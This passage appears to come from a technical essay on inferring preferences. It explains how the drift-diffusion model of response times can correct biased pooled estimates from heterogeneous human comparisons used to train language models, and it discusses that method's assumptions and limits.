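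Timing might also help with one state and two actions, where frequencies couldn't separate slips from preference shocks. Suppose the agent takes one action 85 per cent of the time. With Gumbel shocks of scale 1, the average gap is 2.2 when it takes that action and 1.1 when it takes the other, so the less frequent action should be slower. If the less frequent action is instead a slip after the decision, it should take as long as the usual one. But these predictions depend on the model of timing, and the most popular model in psychology predicts equal times even without slips.

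### Response times from people who disagree

In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a limit of b in favour of one of two options. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v, the difference in utility between the two. If we ignore response times, the chance of choosing the first option is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), which is softmax for two actions.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to the comparisons that companies use to train language models. Many anonymous people each say which of two answers they prefer, and the usual method fits a single reward to all of them. As with hidden types, pooling can mislead. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer answer A by 1 unit, 30 per cent prefer B by 4 units, and b is ½. On average, people prefer B by 0.5 units, but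 A wins 52 per cent of the comparisons, so the pooled estimate slightly favours A.

Tracking each person over many comparisons would solve this, but the data are usually anonymous. Response times can help instead, because the people who strongly prefer B decide in about half the time. Echenique and colleagues multiply each choice (+1 for A, −1 for B) by a weight that depends only on the time taken, and average the results. With b = ½, a choice at time 0.05 gets a weight of 8, one at 0.12 a weight of 2.2, one at 0.25 a weight of 0.3, and one at 0.5 a weight of almost zero. They prove that, even with only one choice per person, this average equals the true average preference, apart from sampling error, however preferences vary between people.

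The weights depend on b, which the method estimates from the fastest responses. Drift hardly matters over very short times, so how rare very quick decisions are depends mainly on how far away the limit is. In simulations and in a data set of choices between earlier and later payments, the method did as well as one that was given b. The estimate based on choices alone had a bias that more data didn't remove.

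The theorem assumes that b is the same for everyone. If some people are hasty, the method will treat their quick responses as signs of strong preferences. Accidental clicks are a more serious problem, because the fastest responses get the largest weights. Reading time also has to be subtracted from response times, and people who compare two long answers may spend most of their time reading. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for its proposed use, because the real data involved payments, not text, and standard training data sets don't record response times.

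Trajectories raise further problems. The log must include a time for every decision, and the agent must be free to take as long as it likes. In a game such as Lunar Lander, the spacecraft keeps falling while the player thinks, so waiting is itself an action. A person walking through a maze may also plan several moves at once, then pause before the first and make the rest quickly, even though the later choices are no clearer. The drift-diffusion model covers only two options, while the agent on O'Briant's grid has five. Response times also reveal differences in Q, and averaging these over a mixed population doesn't give the average reward, because each person's V depends nonlinearly on their own Q values. A learner would need enough timed decisions from each person, or each type of person, to work out their values separately.
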